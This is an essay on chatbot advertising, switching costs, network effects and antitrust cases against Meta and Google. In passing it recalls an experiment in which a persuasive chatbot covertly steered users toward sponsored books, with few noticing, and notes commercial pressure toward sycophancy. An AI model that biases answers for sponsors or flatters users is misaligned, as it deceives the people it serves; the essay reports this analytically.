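Most advertising is far less effective than the persuasive chatbot was with books. In 2021, the economists Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman published estimates of how television advertising affected sales of 288 American consumer brands. Doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For more than 80% of the brands, a little more advertising would have lost money.

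The returns on online advertising are hard to measure. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of people. In a typical experiment, the range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide, so the same result could mean a 50% loss or a 50% profit for the advertiser. People's spending varies so much from week to week that it hides the effect of an ad that costs a few cents.

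If advertisers cannot tell what an ad caused, they may pay for clicks that changed nothing, which weakens the premise that markets reward influence. OpenAI reports that one online retailer's ChatGPT ads brought in three times what they cost over 28 days, but that figure does not show how many of the sales would have happened without the ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion annual rate, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads.

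The conditions of the book experiment made its participants easier to influence than a television audience. They had come to choose a book, the choice cost them nothing, and they had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone who half-watches a commercial goes shopping days later, among brands they have bought for years. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar purchase are more like the book participants, so the effect a persuasive assistant could have probably lies between the television figures and the higher book figures.

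Attention limits political persuasion more than commercial persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the 2025 experiments, consider it perhaps the most important limit, because long conversations full of facts persuade best and it is unclear how many people would choose to have them outside a paid survey. Shoppers have a better reason to keep talking, since they want the information.

Rivals limit persuasion too, but in most of these experiments nobody argued for the other side. Two parties or two shoe shops using the same model might largely cancel out each other's influence. Search Engine Land reports that when someone mentioned a brand such as Netflix or DoorDash to ChatGPT, it sometimes showed an ad for a direct competitor. But a competitor can only respond to what it can see. If an assistant describes one publisher's novel warmly and another's in a single dull sentence, the second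 publisher will never know, so the shopper won't hear an objection.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Commercial chatbots do not yet openly do what the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment did. ChatGPT is the largest test of what they do instead. OpenAI began showing ads to its American users in February 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* describes the first rules. Users under 18 would see no ads, and none would appear around sensitive subjects such as health or politics. The choice of ad would depend on the topic, earlier chats and how the user had responded to previous ads. Free users could refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

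ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Advertisers could buy ads in one country in April and in 63 by 24 September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). By early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized ad revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays and $1 billion in August. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the latest figure follows Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and may not last. Even at that rate, ChatGPT would earn about $750 million a quarter from ads, roughly 1% of Meta's ad revenue for the same period.

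What advertisers pay for has also changed. OpenAI says that most campaigns now bid for either clicks or outcomes. With outcome-based bidding, the system looks for people likely to do something the advertiser wants, such as buy the product or sign up, and learns from reports of who did. This rewards the software for something much closer to a sale than a click. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction.

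On its page about the test, OpenAI promises that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers, and calls this "answer independence". If it keeps this promise, ChatGPT is closer to the placement version of the book experiment than to the persuasive one, and its ads may be no more powerful than ads elsewhere.

Outside researchers have audited who sees ads on ChatGPT. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss the audit, which they carried out with Ro Encarnación, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, published by the Brookings Institution in October. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 simulated accounts for people with different incomes and racial backgrounds, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company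 rather than a particular product.

Simulated users with lower incomes saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so the odds were about 45% lower for a user with $30,000 more income. The audit could not establish why. The simulated users may have talked about different things, or advertisers may have targeted different groups.

An answer may favour a product even when ads are clearly separated from it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether training has biased the answers towards a product, because they cannot see the training data or methods. An outside team could compare answers about advertisers with answers about similar companies that do not advertise, but a small bias would be hard to distinguish from a justified preference for the better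 product.

The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to OpenAI's business. Advertising is not central yet, since the company expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. But the temptation to use persuasion is easy to see, because in the book experiment, moving from placement to persuasion more than doubled the number of sponsored choices. OpenAI also says it will explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways in ChatGPT", which could mean anything from a better-looking ad to a sales assistant inside the chat.

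Its competitors have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and that Microsoft places them in Copilot. Both companies draw these ads from their existing advertising systems, so a business that already advertises on Google may not need to do anything new to appear beside an AI-written summary.

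According to Landes, in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT for Free Users in the U.S*, Anthropic markets Claude as ad-free and mocked chatbot ads during the Super Bowl. It is betting that ads will drive people away from ChatGPT. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* suggests that the bet may fail, because most members of its consumer panel would put up with ads in return for free access. They did object to ads that blur the line between helpful information and paid promotion, so they might leave a chatbot that biased its answers. But in the book experiment, fewer than one person in four noticed the bias.

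## What keeps users from leaving?

A user who notices that a service is steering them may still find it hard to leave. One reason is the switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, effort, data or habit by moving to another service. The other is the network effect, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it.

### What a person gives up

Suppose a woman who has used Instagram since 2014 wants to leave. She would lose touch with cousins who post only there and miss notices from a photography club that has no website. She could download her pictures, but they would no longer appear with her friends' comments. She would also have to learn how to use the new service and put up with bad recommendations until the service had enough data on her tastes.

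Habit also keeps her from leaving, because she opens the app at the bus stop without really deciding to. Defaults, which apply when a user does nothing, keep people from leaving too. Most people in the experiment on X's feed were using the version that X selects for them. Many subscriptions renew by default, and *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) estimates that difficulty cancelling, or remembering to cancel, roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average.

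A chatbot's memory of the user adds a newer barrier to leaving. After two years, an assistant may have stored details of a user's penicillin allergy, half-written novel and divorce, and the user would have to explain all of it again to a rival. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that when the memory includes intimate disclosures, leaving is also psychologically difficult. The argument is theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

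A person gains by switching only if:

rival's advantage > switching cost + value lost because others stay behind

All three amounts have to cover the same period. If moving takes $60 worth of effort and the person expects to use the new service for a year, the switching cost is $5 a month.

### A better service that nobody joins

Suppose 100 friends use one service, and having the others there is worth $25 a month to each of them. A new service would be worth $10 a month more to each if they all switched, but anyone who switched alone would lose the $25 and end up $15 a month worse off. So nobody switches, even if switching itself costs nothing, and the group misses out on $1,000 a month.

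If all 100 moved on the same day, each would be $10 better off. Suppose each friend on the same service contributes an equal share of the $25, so that having half of them there is worth half as much. Once 20 have moved, the new service is worth $10 + $5 = $15 to someone deciding whether to follow, while the old one is worth $20, so they stay. Once 40 have moved, the new service is worth $20 and the old one $15. The two are worth the same when 30 have moved, and past that point the rest have reason to follow without further persuasion. But somebody still has to get the first 30 to trust one another's promises to move.

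Interoperability means that people on different services can reach each other, as customers of different phone companies can. If a connection between the two services preserved 80% of the value of a friend on the other one, a person moving alone would lose $5 instead of $25 and come out $5 ahead, so nobody would need to coordinate. If it preserved only half the value, a person moving alone would still end up worse off, but a group of about ten moving together would be enough to make switching worthwhile.

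The students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok together faced a similar problem, but their alternative was a month without the app, so a connection to a rival service would not have helped them.

### Bargains for newcomers

In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer worked out that when customers find it costly to switch, companies compete hard for new customers and then exploit the ones they have. Suppose leaving costs a customer $30. A company can then charge its existing customers up to $30 more than a rival would without losing them. Each new customer is worth up to $30 in later profit, so competing companies may offer discounts of up to that amount to sign one up.

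In this simple case, the customer may pay about the same in total as without switching costs. Klemperer later argued that switching costs usually raise prices overall, partly because companies with many captive customers are reluctant to cut prices to attract new ones.

Users of a free service look at ads instead of paying. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the ruling in a monopoly case against Meta, describes how Meta introduces a new feature with few ads and adds more once people are using it. The share of posts that were ads in Facebook's mobile feed tripled from 2014 to 2022. Stories, which are posts that vanish after a day, and Reels, Meta's short videos, both started with almost no ads. One Meta executive told colleagues that the company had to "provide consumers the formats they want first and monetize second".

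This fits Klemperer's result, but it doesn't show that switching costs were the reason. Meta may have needed time to work out where ads would annoy people least. Users also seem to mind the ads only a little, since a group that Facebook showed no ads spent just 7% more time on it.

Replacing today's services with a kinder competitor may help only for a while. ChatGPT, for example, had no ads for its first three years. A new service that treats its users well may keep doing so, or it may not have enough users yet to be worth exploiting.

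### Three assistants on one phone

People mostly use chatbots alone, so they leave no friends behind when they switch. They can also try a second assistant without giving up the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% had used at least three. Most of those who had changed their main assistant had left ChatGPT, including 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini and 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude. But the survey recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, where people are unusually likely to try new software.

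Payment records cover a much broader group. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. They narrowed a dataset of 174 million consumers to the 82 million whose main card they could probably see (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). Only 2.9% of those 82 million were paying for one of these services. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying it a year later, and switching rose when a company released a major new model.

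Customers who stop paying have not always gone to a rival. Some return to the free version of the same chatbot, and others start paying through an employer. The bank PNC is more optimistic about retention, and CBS News reports its finding that AI subscriptions last seven months on average and are "getting stickier". PNC's figures are closer to the Harvard data than they sound. If the same fraction of subscribers cancelled every month, an average of seven months would mean about 16% were still subscribed after a year, which is below even the lowest figure in the Harvard data. PNC's average may be too low, though, if it counts subscriptions that are still running.

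Users on free plans also say they would readily leave. In a May 2026 poll by Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission, 76.7% of them said they would move to another free service if quality fell (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch*, 2026). Saying so is easier than switching, and 91% of the people who named a main tool named ChatGPT or Gemini.

*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. A company can lose market share without losing users. Research from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that big launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users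 from one another.

So far, no chatbot company looks hard to leave, but that may be changing. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several assistants had become less common as each became more capable. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes how Google has begun connecting Gemini to its users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search. This could make Gemini harder to leave, because a rival can copy its abilities more easily than it can copy twenty years of a user's email.

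### Moving an assistant's memory

Companies that want to win users from a rival have a reason to make memories easy to move, and in 2026 several did. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which replies with a summary of the information it has about them, and then paste that summary into Gemini. They can also download their old conversations and upload them to Gemini, in up to five files a day of up to 5 gigabytes each. Claude has a similar tool, which Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says takes only a little copying and pasting.

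This takes a few minutes and removes much of the barrier, but the new assistant gets only what the old one puts in its summary. If ChatGPT has learned from hundreds of conversations that someone likes blunt criticism of their writing but not of their cooking, the summary may leave that out. The old company could also make its assistant include less in the summary. Moving also gives a second company a copy of the user's data, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models on them.

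*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) discusses a more ambitious version, in which a language model reads the data a person has exported from many services and uses it on their behalf. Exporting data from companies such as Google and Amazon now takes several steps and produces large files in assorted formats, with no advice on what to do with them. A language model could make sense of these files, but whoever ran the model would then know more about the person than any of the original companies did. According to the paper, this problem should be temporary, because people can change providers or run a model on their own computer, though few people run their own model today.

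Easy copying may also have a long-term drawback. *Beyond Provenance* (Lin, 2026) models memory as something the user and the company must keep up to date together. In the model, portability and competition give more services access to a person's memory now but reduce the amount of useful memory in the long run. This reduction is plausible if a company takes less care over a memory that its rivals can copy freely. The model does not show how large the effect would be. Users worried about manipulation might also be glad if companies remembered less.

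### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is meant to lower both kinds of barrier to leaving. It applies to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates, and most of its duties took effect in March 2024. A gatekeeper must let users transfer their data for free, including by giving services they authorise continuous, real-time access to it. This goes further than Europe's older privacy law, which lets people request a copy of their data but allows up to a month to provide it.

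The Act's interoperability duty covers messaging. WhatsApp and Messenger must connect with any rival messaging service in the EU that asks and meets the technical requirements. The duty began with text messages, pictures and files between two people. It extended to groups in September 2025, two years after the Commission designated the services, and will extend to calls in September 2027.

The results have been modest. Google and TikTok built tools that let other services fetch a user's data with permission, but nobody appears to have shown that many people changed services as a result. WhatsApp has a duty to accept requests to connect, but this achieves little if its strongest rivals don't make any. It announced its first two connections in November 2025, to BirdyChat and Haiket, both little-known apps. Signal and Threema, which are better known and sell themselves on privacy, had said they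 did not want to connect because it could weaken the protection they offer.

The Act also does not require Instagram to show its users' posts to friends who have moved elsewhere, though that connection would matter most to someone leaving a feed. In the example of the 100 friends, transferring data could reduce only the switching cost, which was already zero, so the $25 would remain.

Google does not offer its memory import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and does not explain why on its help page. So Europeans have the strongest legal right to move their data but lack one of the simplest ways to do it.

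### Choosing the algorithm

Users might not have to leave a platform if they could replace its ranking. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have proposed "middleware", recommendation software that independent companies would run on top of a large platform. A person could then drop engagement ranking and keep their contacts and history. The small social network Bluesky already lets its users subscribe to different feeds.

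Middleware would work only if people could tell a good algorithm from a bad one. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested this with 284 Americans, who repeatedly chose from lists of lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much the participant would value them, given their attitude to risk. The other also factored in the cost to an imaginary platform, so it favoured lotteries that suited the participant's taste but paid out less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

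The biased ranking lowered the average value of the lotteries people chose by $0.70 a round, or by $0.57 after adjusting for their attitudes to risk. People did adapt somewhat, choosing the top-listed lottery 21% of the time when the ranking was biased, compared with 45% when it served their interests.

Schleef then gave each participant $1 to spend on changing the odds of which algorithm would run the last ten rounds. Keeping the odds even was free, and guaranteeing one algorithm cost the whole dollar. On average, participants paid a net $0.14 towards the better algorithm. The amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering consumers a choice may not be enough to protect them, although platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations.

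The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Spending a dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, so it made financial sense only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other. The difference never reached $2, so the most profitable bid was zero for everyone, and participants had no financial reason to bid more when they had gained more. They might be more attentive if more were at stake, or if they were told plainly what each algorithm was for.

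Still, the task was easier than choosing a feed, because every lottery had its odds printed beside it. Users choosing a feed aren't told how likely its posts are to be true or how they will feel about them the next day. If one feed were also the default, most users might never choose one themselves.

### How MySpace and TikTok got past the barriers

Network effects speed up a platform's decline as well as its rise, because each friend who leaves gives the others less reason to stay. MySpace had the advantage of being the largest social network in the United States soon after News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005. Facebook still overtook it there in 2009, and News Corporation sold it two years later for about $35 million.

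TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, got around network effects with a feed that chooses videos by a viewer's interests, so new users don't need friends on the app. By early 2025 more than 170 million Americans were using it each month. Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were spending 17% to 26% less time on Facebook because of it.

People's Facebook contacts had also become less valuable over time. After a decade, many people's friend lists were full of half-forgotten classmates, and close friends had moved their conversations to group chats. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. Contacts do little to keep people on a service if they no longer visit it to see those contacts.

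### The case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued Meta in 2020. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", where its only rivals were Snapchat and a small service called MeWe, and that it had protected this monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. He found that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that it has about 30% of the time people spend in this wider market. The FTC's own expert estimated that Meta's share was 54% without YouTube, which Boasberg also considered too low for a monopoly.

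Boasberg relied heavily on what people do when they are paid to use a service less or lose access to it. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, paid some of 6,000 recruits $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. People who cut back on Facebook spent the largest share of the freed time on YouTube, followed by Instagram, which Meta also owns, and then TikTok. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Instagram there rose by 150% in nine months, compared with about 25% in a combination of other countries that List had matched to India.

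This is good evidence that people can move their time easily, but weaker evidence that they can leave. Almost everyone already has several of these apps, so someone can halve their time on Instagram without losing any contacts, and List's recruits gave up most of their use while keeping their accounts. The ruling is also about the present, and Boasberg allowed that the FTC's narrower market might have existed when the agency sued.

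That point is now central to the appeal, which the FTC announced in January 2026. According to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the agency argued in May that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly at the time of the lawsuit, not the trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal in June. In early October, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case. By contrast, two federal judges have found that Google illegally monopolised search and advertising markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*.

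### A different company, the same feed

The evidence that helped Meta in court is much less reassuring about its business practice. Boasberg found that the main features of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had become nearly identical. People spend most of their time on each app watching videos that an algorithm picks for them. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

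Competition has made rival services more alike. Meta responded to TikTok by copying it, and the share of Instagram time that Americans spent on Reels more than tripled in the two years to January 2025. A user who left Facebook for TikTok in 2020 still got a ranked feed funded by advertising, and users who stayed with Meta soon had much the same feed. Easy switching between such services may even strengthen the practice, because each company has to work harder to hold users' attention.

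Users have had some chances to avoid ads and have rarely taken them. European regulators require Meta to offer versions of its apps without ads, which cost €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 on a phone. Fewer than one user in 10,000 has signed up. The rest may not mind the ads, or may mind them less than paying for something that used to be free.

Users can still avoid advertising by choosing a chatbot without ads. They have less choice about sycophancy, because companies without ads also depend on customers enjoying the conversation enough to come back.

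## Does data from users protect the leading companies from rivals?

Meta could copy the format of TikTok's feed but not TikTok's records of what each viewer had watched, skipped and rewatched. If such records improve a service, and a better service attracts more users, who then generate more data, the largest company's lead may keep growing. This cycle is called a data network effect.

The loop can break in several places. A company may already have so much data that more doesn't improve its product. Users may not notice or care about the improvement. A rival may also be able to get equally useful data, perhaps because a court orders the leader to share its own.

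### Learning about everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled companies that compete while learning from their customers. They distinguish learning across users, where data from some customers improve the product for others, from learning within a user, where the data improve it only for the customer they came from. A self-driving car company learns across users when one car meets an unusual junction and every other car then handles it better. A Nest thermostat, an example in Oxera's *Is knowledge power?*, learns mainly within a user, because knowing when one family gets up does little to improve the thermostat next door.

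Only learning across users produces a data network effect. Learning about one user instead creates a switching cost, as a chatbot's memory does. Suppose an assistant is worth $10 a month to a new user, and each month of use adds 50 cents to that until it reaches $16 after a year. Someone who then switches to a rival that works the same way loses $6 in the first month, $5.50 in the second and so on, for a total of $39.

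The $39 would be the same whether the assistant had a thousand users or a billion. It helps the company keep its customers, but not win over someone who has never used either assistant. It also shrinks if people can take the assistant's memory with them when they switch.

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that people too readily equate learning from customer data with ordinary network effects, and so overstate how much it locks customers in. Unlike the first person to leave a social network, someone who switches to a search engine with better results benefits immediately, even if nobody else switches.

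A ranked feed learns in both ways. It learns from millions of viewers that people who finish videos about sourdough often finish videos about cast-iron pans, then learns from one viewer's last half hour whether she is one of them. Learning about one viewer can be quick, because someone watching 15-second videos gives the feed 100 reactions in 25 minutes. This may partly explain why TikTok could grow so fast against a company with much longer records.

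### Ten times the data, half the mistakes

Prediction usually improves with more data, but by less and less. Suppose a recommender's error rate falls with the amount of data n as follows:

error = constant × n^(−0.3)

If errors are proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, ten times the data roughly halves them, and a hundred times the data cuts them to about a quarter. When a newcomer's recommendations miss 20% of the time, a company with ten times its data misses about 10% of the time, and one with a hundred times its data misses about 5%. The first tenfold increase removes about 10 mistakes per 100 recommendations, while the second removes only about 5 and takes far more data.

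Users would probably notice the difference between error rates of 20% and 5%. If both companies collect a thousand times as much data as before, the leader still has a hundred times as much as the newcomer, but the newcomer's error rate falls to about 2.5% and the leader's to about 0.6%. The newcomer then makes one extra mistake in roughly 53 recommendations, which many people would accept for a nicer design or fewer ads. The gap closes more slowly if data go stale, because companies then have to keep replacing old data.

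The same gap matters more when mistakes are more serious. An extra dull video wastes a second of the viewer's time, but one extra mistake in every 53 would ruin a self-driving car company. The gap also matters more when services are otherwise alike and people compare them side by side.

The loop can keep accelerating only if users respond very strongly to improvements. With this curve, 10% more data cuts errors by only 2.8%. Unless that improvement increases the number of users by more than 10%, each turn of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth levels off.

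Small gaps may not be harmless in advertising, where a data advantage too small for users to notice could still protect a company by raising its income. No user would notice if Meta's system predicted clicks 1% better, but if revenue rose in proportion, the company would earn over $600 million more each quarter. It could spend that on engineers, or on paying phone makers to feature its apps.

### Old logs, sales forecasts and rare searches

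The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search companies that changed how long they kept search records under pressure from policymakers. They found little evidence that keeping records for less time made search results less accurate. Their study is a good test of the value of old data but a weaker test of the value of size, because a company that deletes old searches still collects all its new ones.

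Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for a product improved as the company accumulated more weeks of sales data for it, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category made almost no difference in most cases. A rival shop could apparently learn to forecast demand for a kettle by selling it for long enough, even if it sold far fewer other things. However, Bajari worked for Amazon, which supplied the data, and the finding may not apply to predicting what will hold a teenager's attention, which is a quite different task from forecasting sales.

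Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found more support for a data advantage in searches on Yahoo. Results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching. So what a company knows about each user can help it learn faster from its users as a group.

Separating common searches from rare ones makes these results easier to reconcile. A search engine soon has enough data to identify where people who type "facebook" want to go. But in a year of Bing's records, more than 38.7% of searches were for phrases that people had entered fewer than 100 times. A company learns more from each additional search when the phrase is rare, and the largest company receives the most of these searches.

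### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate the value of data from the other reasons people use Google. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users and recorded their web searches with a browser extension. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

The researchers made one group choose a search engine. Only 1.2% of the group's Google users picked Bing, so the effort of switching was not what kept most of them on Google. The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched. When the payments ended and those who had switched chose again, 33% stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

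Another group received $10 to switch to Bing for only two days, and no instructions after that. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When asked why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

The extension showed some of the people trying Bing its unpaid results in reverse order, with the best last. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share of their later use fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true fall could be as large as 9 points.

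Users respond only weakly to the quality of search results, which limits the data network effect because better results bring in few users. But this also means competition may not protect the quality of what people read. If users barely react when a search engine puts its best results last, they may keep using one that slowly gets worse.

Allcott and colleagues measured the value of more data by following nearly 44,000 phrases that were new to Bing's records. The share of searches that ended in a click on the top result rose by roughly half a percentage point each time the number of searches for a phrase doubled. They estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's overall figure from 23.5% to 24.8%.

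The researchers then simulated several policies for the American desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only choices.

| Policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
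| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

On these estimates, Google's strongest protection is that most people have never properly tried another search engine. A default keeps them from trying alternatives, even when changing it takes almost no effort. Making Bing the permanent default would move far more people to Bing than sharing data would, but it would leave many of them with a search engine they like less.

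The data-sharing estimate is the most speculative of these. It is based only on new phrases and leaves out word of mouth, through which users might learn that Bing had improved. Microsoft supplied Bing's records, and one of the researchers has done litigation consulting for Google, though these ties would favor different companies.

The estimate also concerns a large rival that already has plenty of data. If a start-up has seen a search phrase once, Bing 1,000 times and Google 8,000 times, the researchers' formula gives top-result click rates of about 18.1%, 22.8% and 24.6% respectively. The start-up trails Bing by 4.7 points, more than twice the 1.8 points by which Bing trails Google. Shared data could therefore matter much more to a newcomer than to Bing, if people were willing to try the newcomer.

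### The case against Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside search results. It had done so through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. He reasoned that the deals brought Google more searches, which gave it data to improve its results. Better results attracted more users and more advertising money, some of which Google could spend on further deals. Google spent about $26 billion a year to be the default.

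Because Google deliberately paid to keep its position, this is a poor example of entrenchment that nobody intended.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give rivals some of its data, in order to weaken the loop. Google must provide a list of every web page in its search index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how much the page resembles spam. It must also provide the data on users' behaviour that it uses for two of its models, Glue and RankEmbed, and must release this data at least twice. Rivals pay only the marginal cost of the data. Google does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals.

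Rivals can also show Google's own results while they build something better. In the first year, a rival may use them for up to 40% of its American searches, and the limit then falls over five years. Google can no longer sign exclusive deals of the kind Mehta condemned, and new default agreements can last at most a year.

Mehta rejected the harsher proposals. Google keeps its Chrome browser and can still pay to be the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that he feared a ban on payments would hurt small browser companies that depend on the money and raise the price of phones. He also declined to make Google share its advertising data, because the government had not given enough evidence that this would increase competition.

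If Allcott and colleagues are right, Mehta chose one of the weaker remedies for moving people from Google to Bing. But he also wanted to help newer companies, and those whose chatbots answer general questions can apply for the data. The data's practical value is uncertain. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, says that Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, and worries that Mehta narrowed the data sharing so much that it may not work. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* says the remedy could work if the committee of technical experts overseeing it has enough staff, but warns that Google has used its discretion to undermine similar remedies in Europe.

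The data sharing has been slow to start. Google asked Mehta to suspend it during its appeal. He refused in May 2026, partly because the sharing was "still months away", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Later that month, he was still deciding how much Google could see of the confidential information that rivals give the committee, including their plans to compete with Google.

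Google and the enforcers both want the appeals court to change the outcome. In July, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the enforcers were asking the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October, Google asked the court to reverse the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have requested a hearing as soon as 9 December. The court may therefore change the remedy before anyone can measure its effect on competition.

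A separate case over Google's advertising technology has also ended without a break-up. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the judges in both cases left Google's main competitive advantages in place. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government.

### Rivals that started without the data

ChatGPT is good evidence that a company can challenge Google without Google's records. Before releasing it in 2022, OpenAI had trained its model mainly on existing text, much of it from the public web, and on examples and ratings from paid workers. By the time he was considering remedies, Mehta regarded such chatbots as a formidable new threat to search engines.

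Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make entry easier still. A start-up can adapt one without first attracting millions of users, because it gets much of the benefit of the original developer's training. But it depends on somebody continuing to publish good models, and it still has to pay for computers and find customers.

Experiments suggest that user data add little to a model's ability to persuade. In the book experiment, the Chinese models did about as well as Google's, and tailoring political arguments to the individual barely helped. A company with billions of users might still learn something from months of conversations that a nine-minute experiment would miss, but nobody has shown that this would be enough to keep rivals out.

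Large companies do have an advantage in current information. A chatbot that answers questions about yesterday's election needs to search the web, and building a search index is expensive. Smaller companies can rent the services they lack. Sen (2024) describes a small search company that used the market leader's autocomplete service to generate its suggestions. Renting lowers the barrier to entry but leaves a company dependent on a rival that could withdraw the service or raise its price.

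The personal data that Google is connecting to Gemini mostly help it learn about the individual user they come from. They could therefore improve Gemini for people who already use Google's other services, without giving it a similar lead with everyone else. Google can also put Gemini in front of its existing users every day, which may help Gemini more than the data do, given how many participants kept using Bing after they were persuaded to try it.

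The most important data in advertising are records of who bought something after seeing an ad. Meta and Google have had many years to collect them. But advertisers have these records too, and can report the same sale to several companies. OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly even though it started without such records. Still, advertising is probably where data protect the leaders most, because even a slight improvement in prediction can be worth a lot in an auction. It is also where there is the least public evidence, because the companies rarely let outsiders test this effect.

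### The company and the practice

Data from users protect a leading company, mainly against small newcomers and in services that get many rare requests. The evidence does not suggest that this protection grows without limit. In search, where the evidence is best, Google seems to owe its lead more to defaults and to people's unfamiliarity with the alternatives than to the amount of user data it holds. A company with a large data lead could still lose its position within a few years if a rival found a different source of data or offered a different kind of product.

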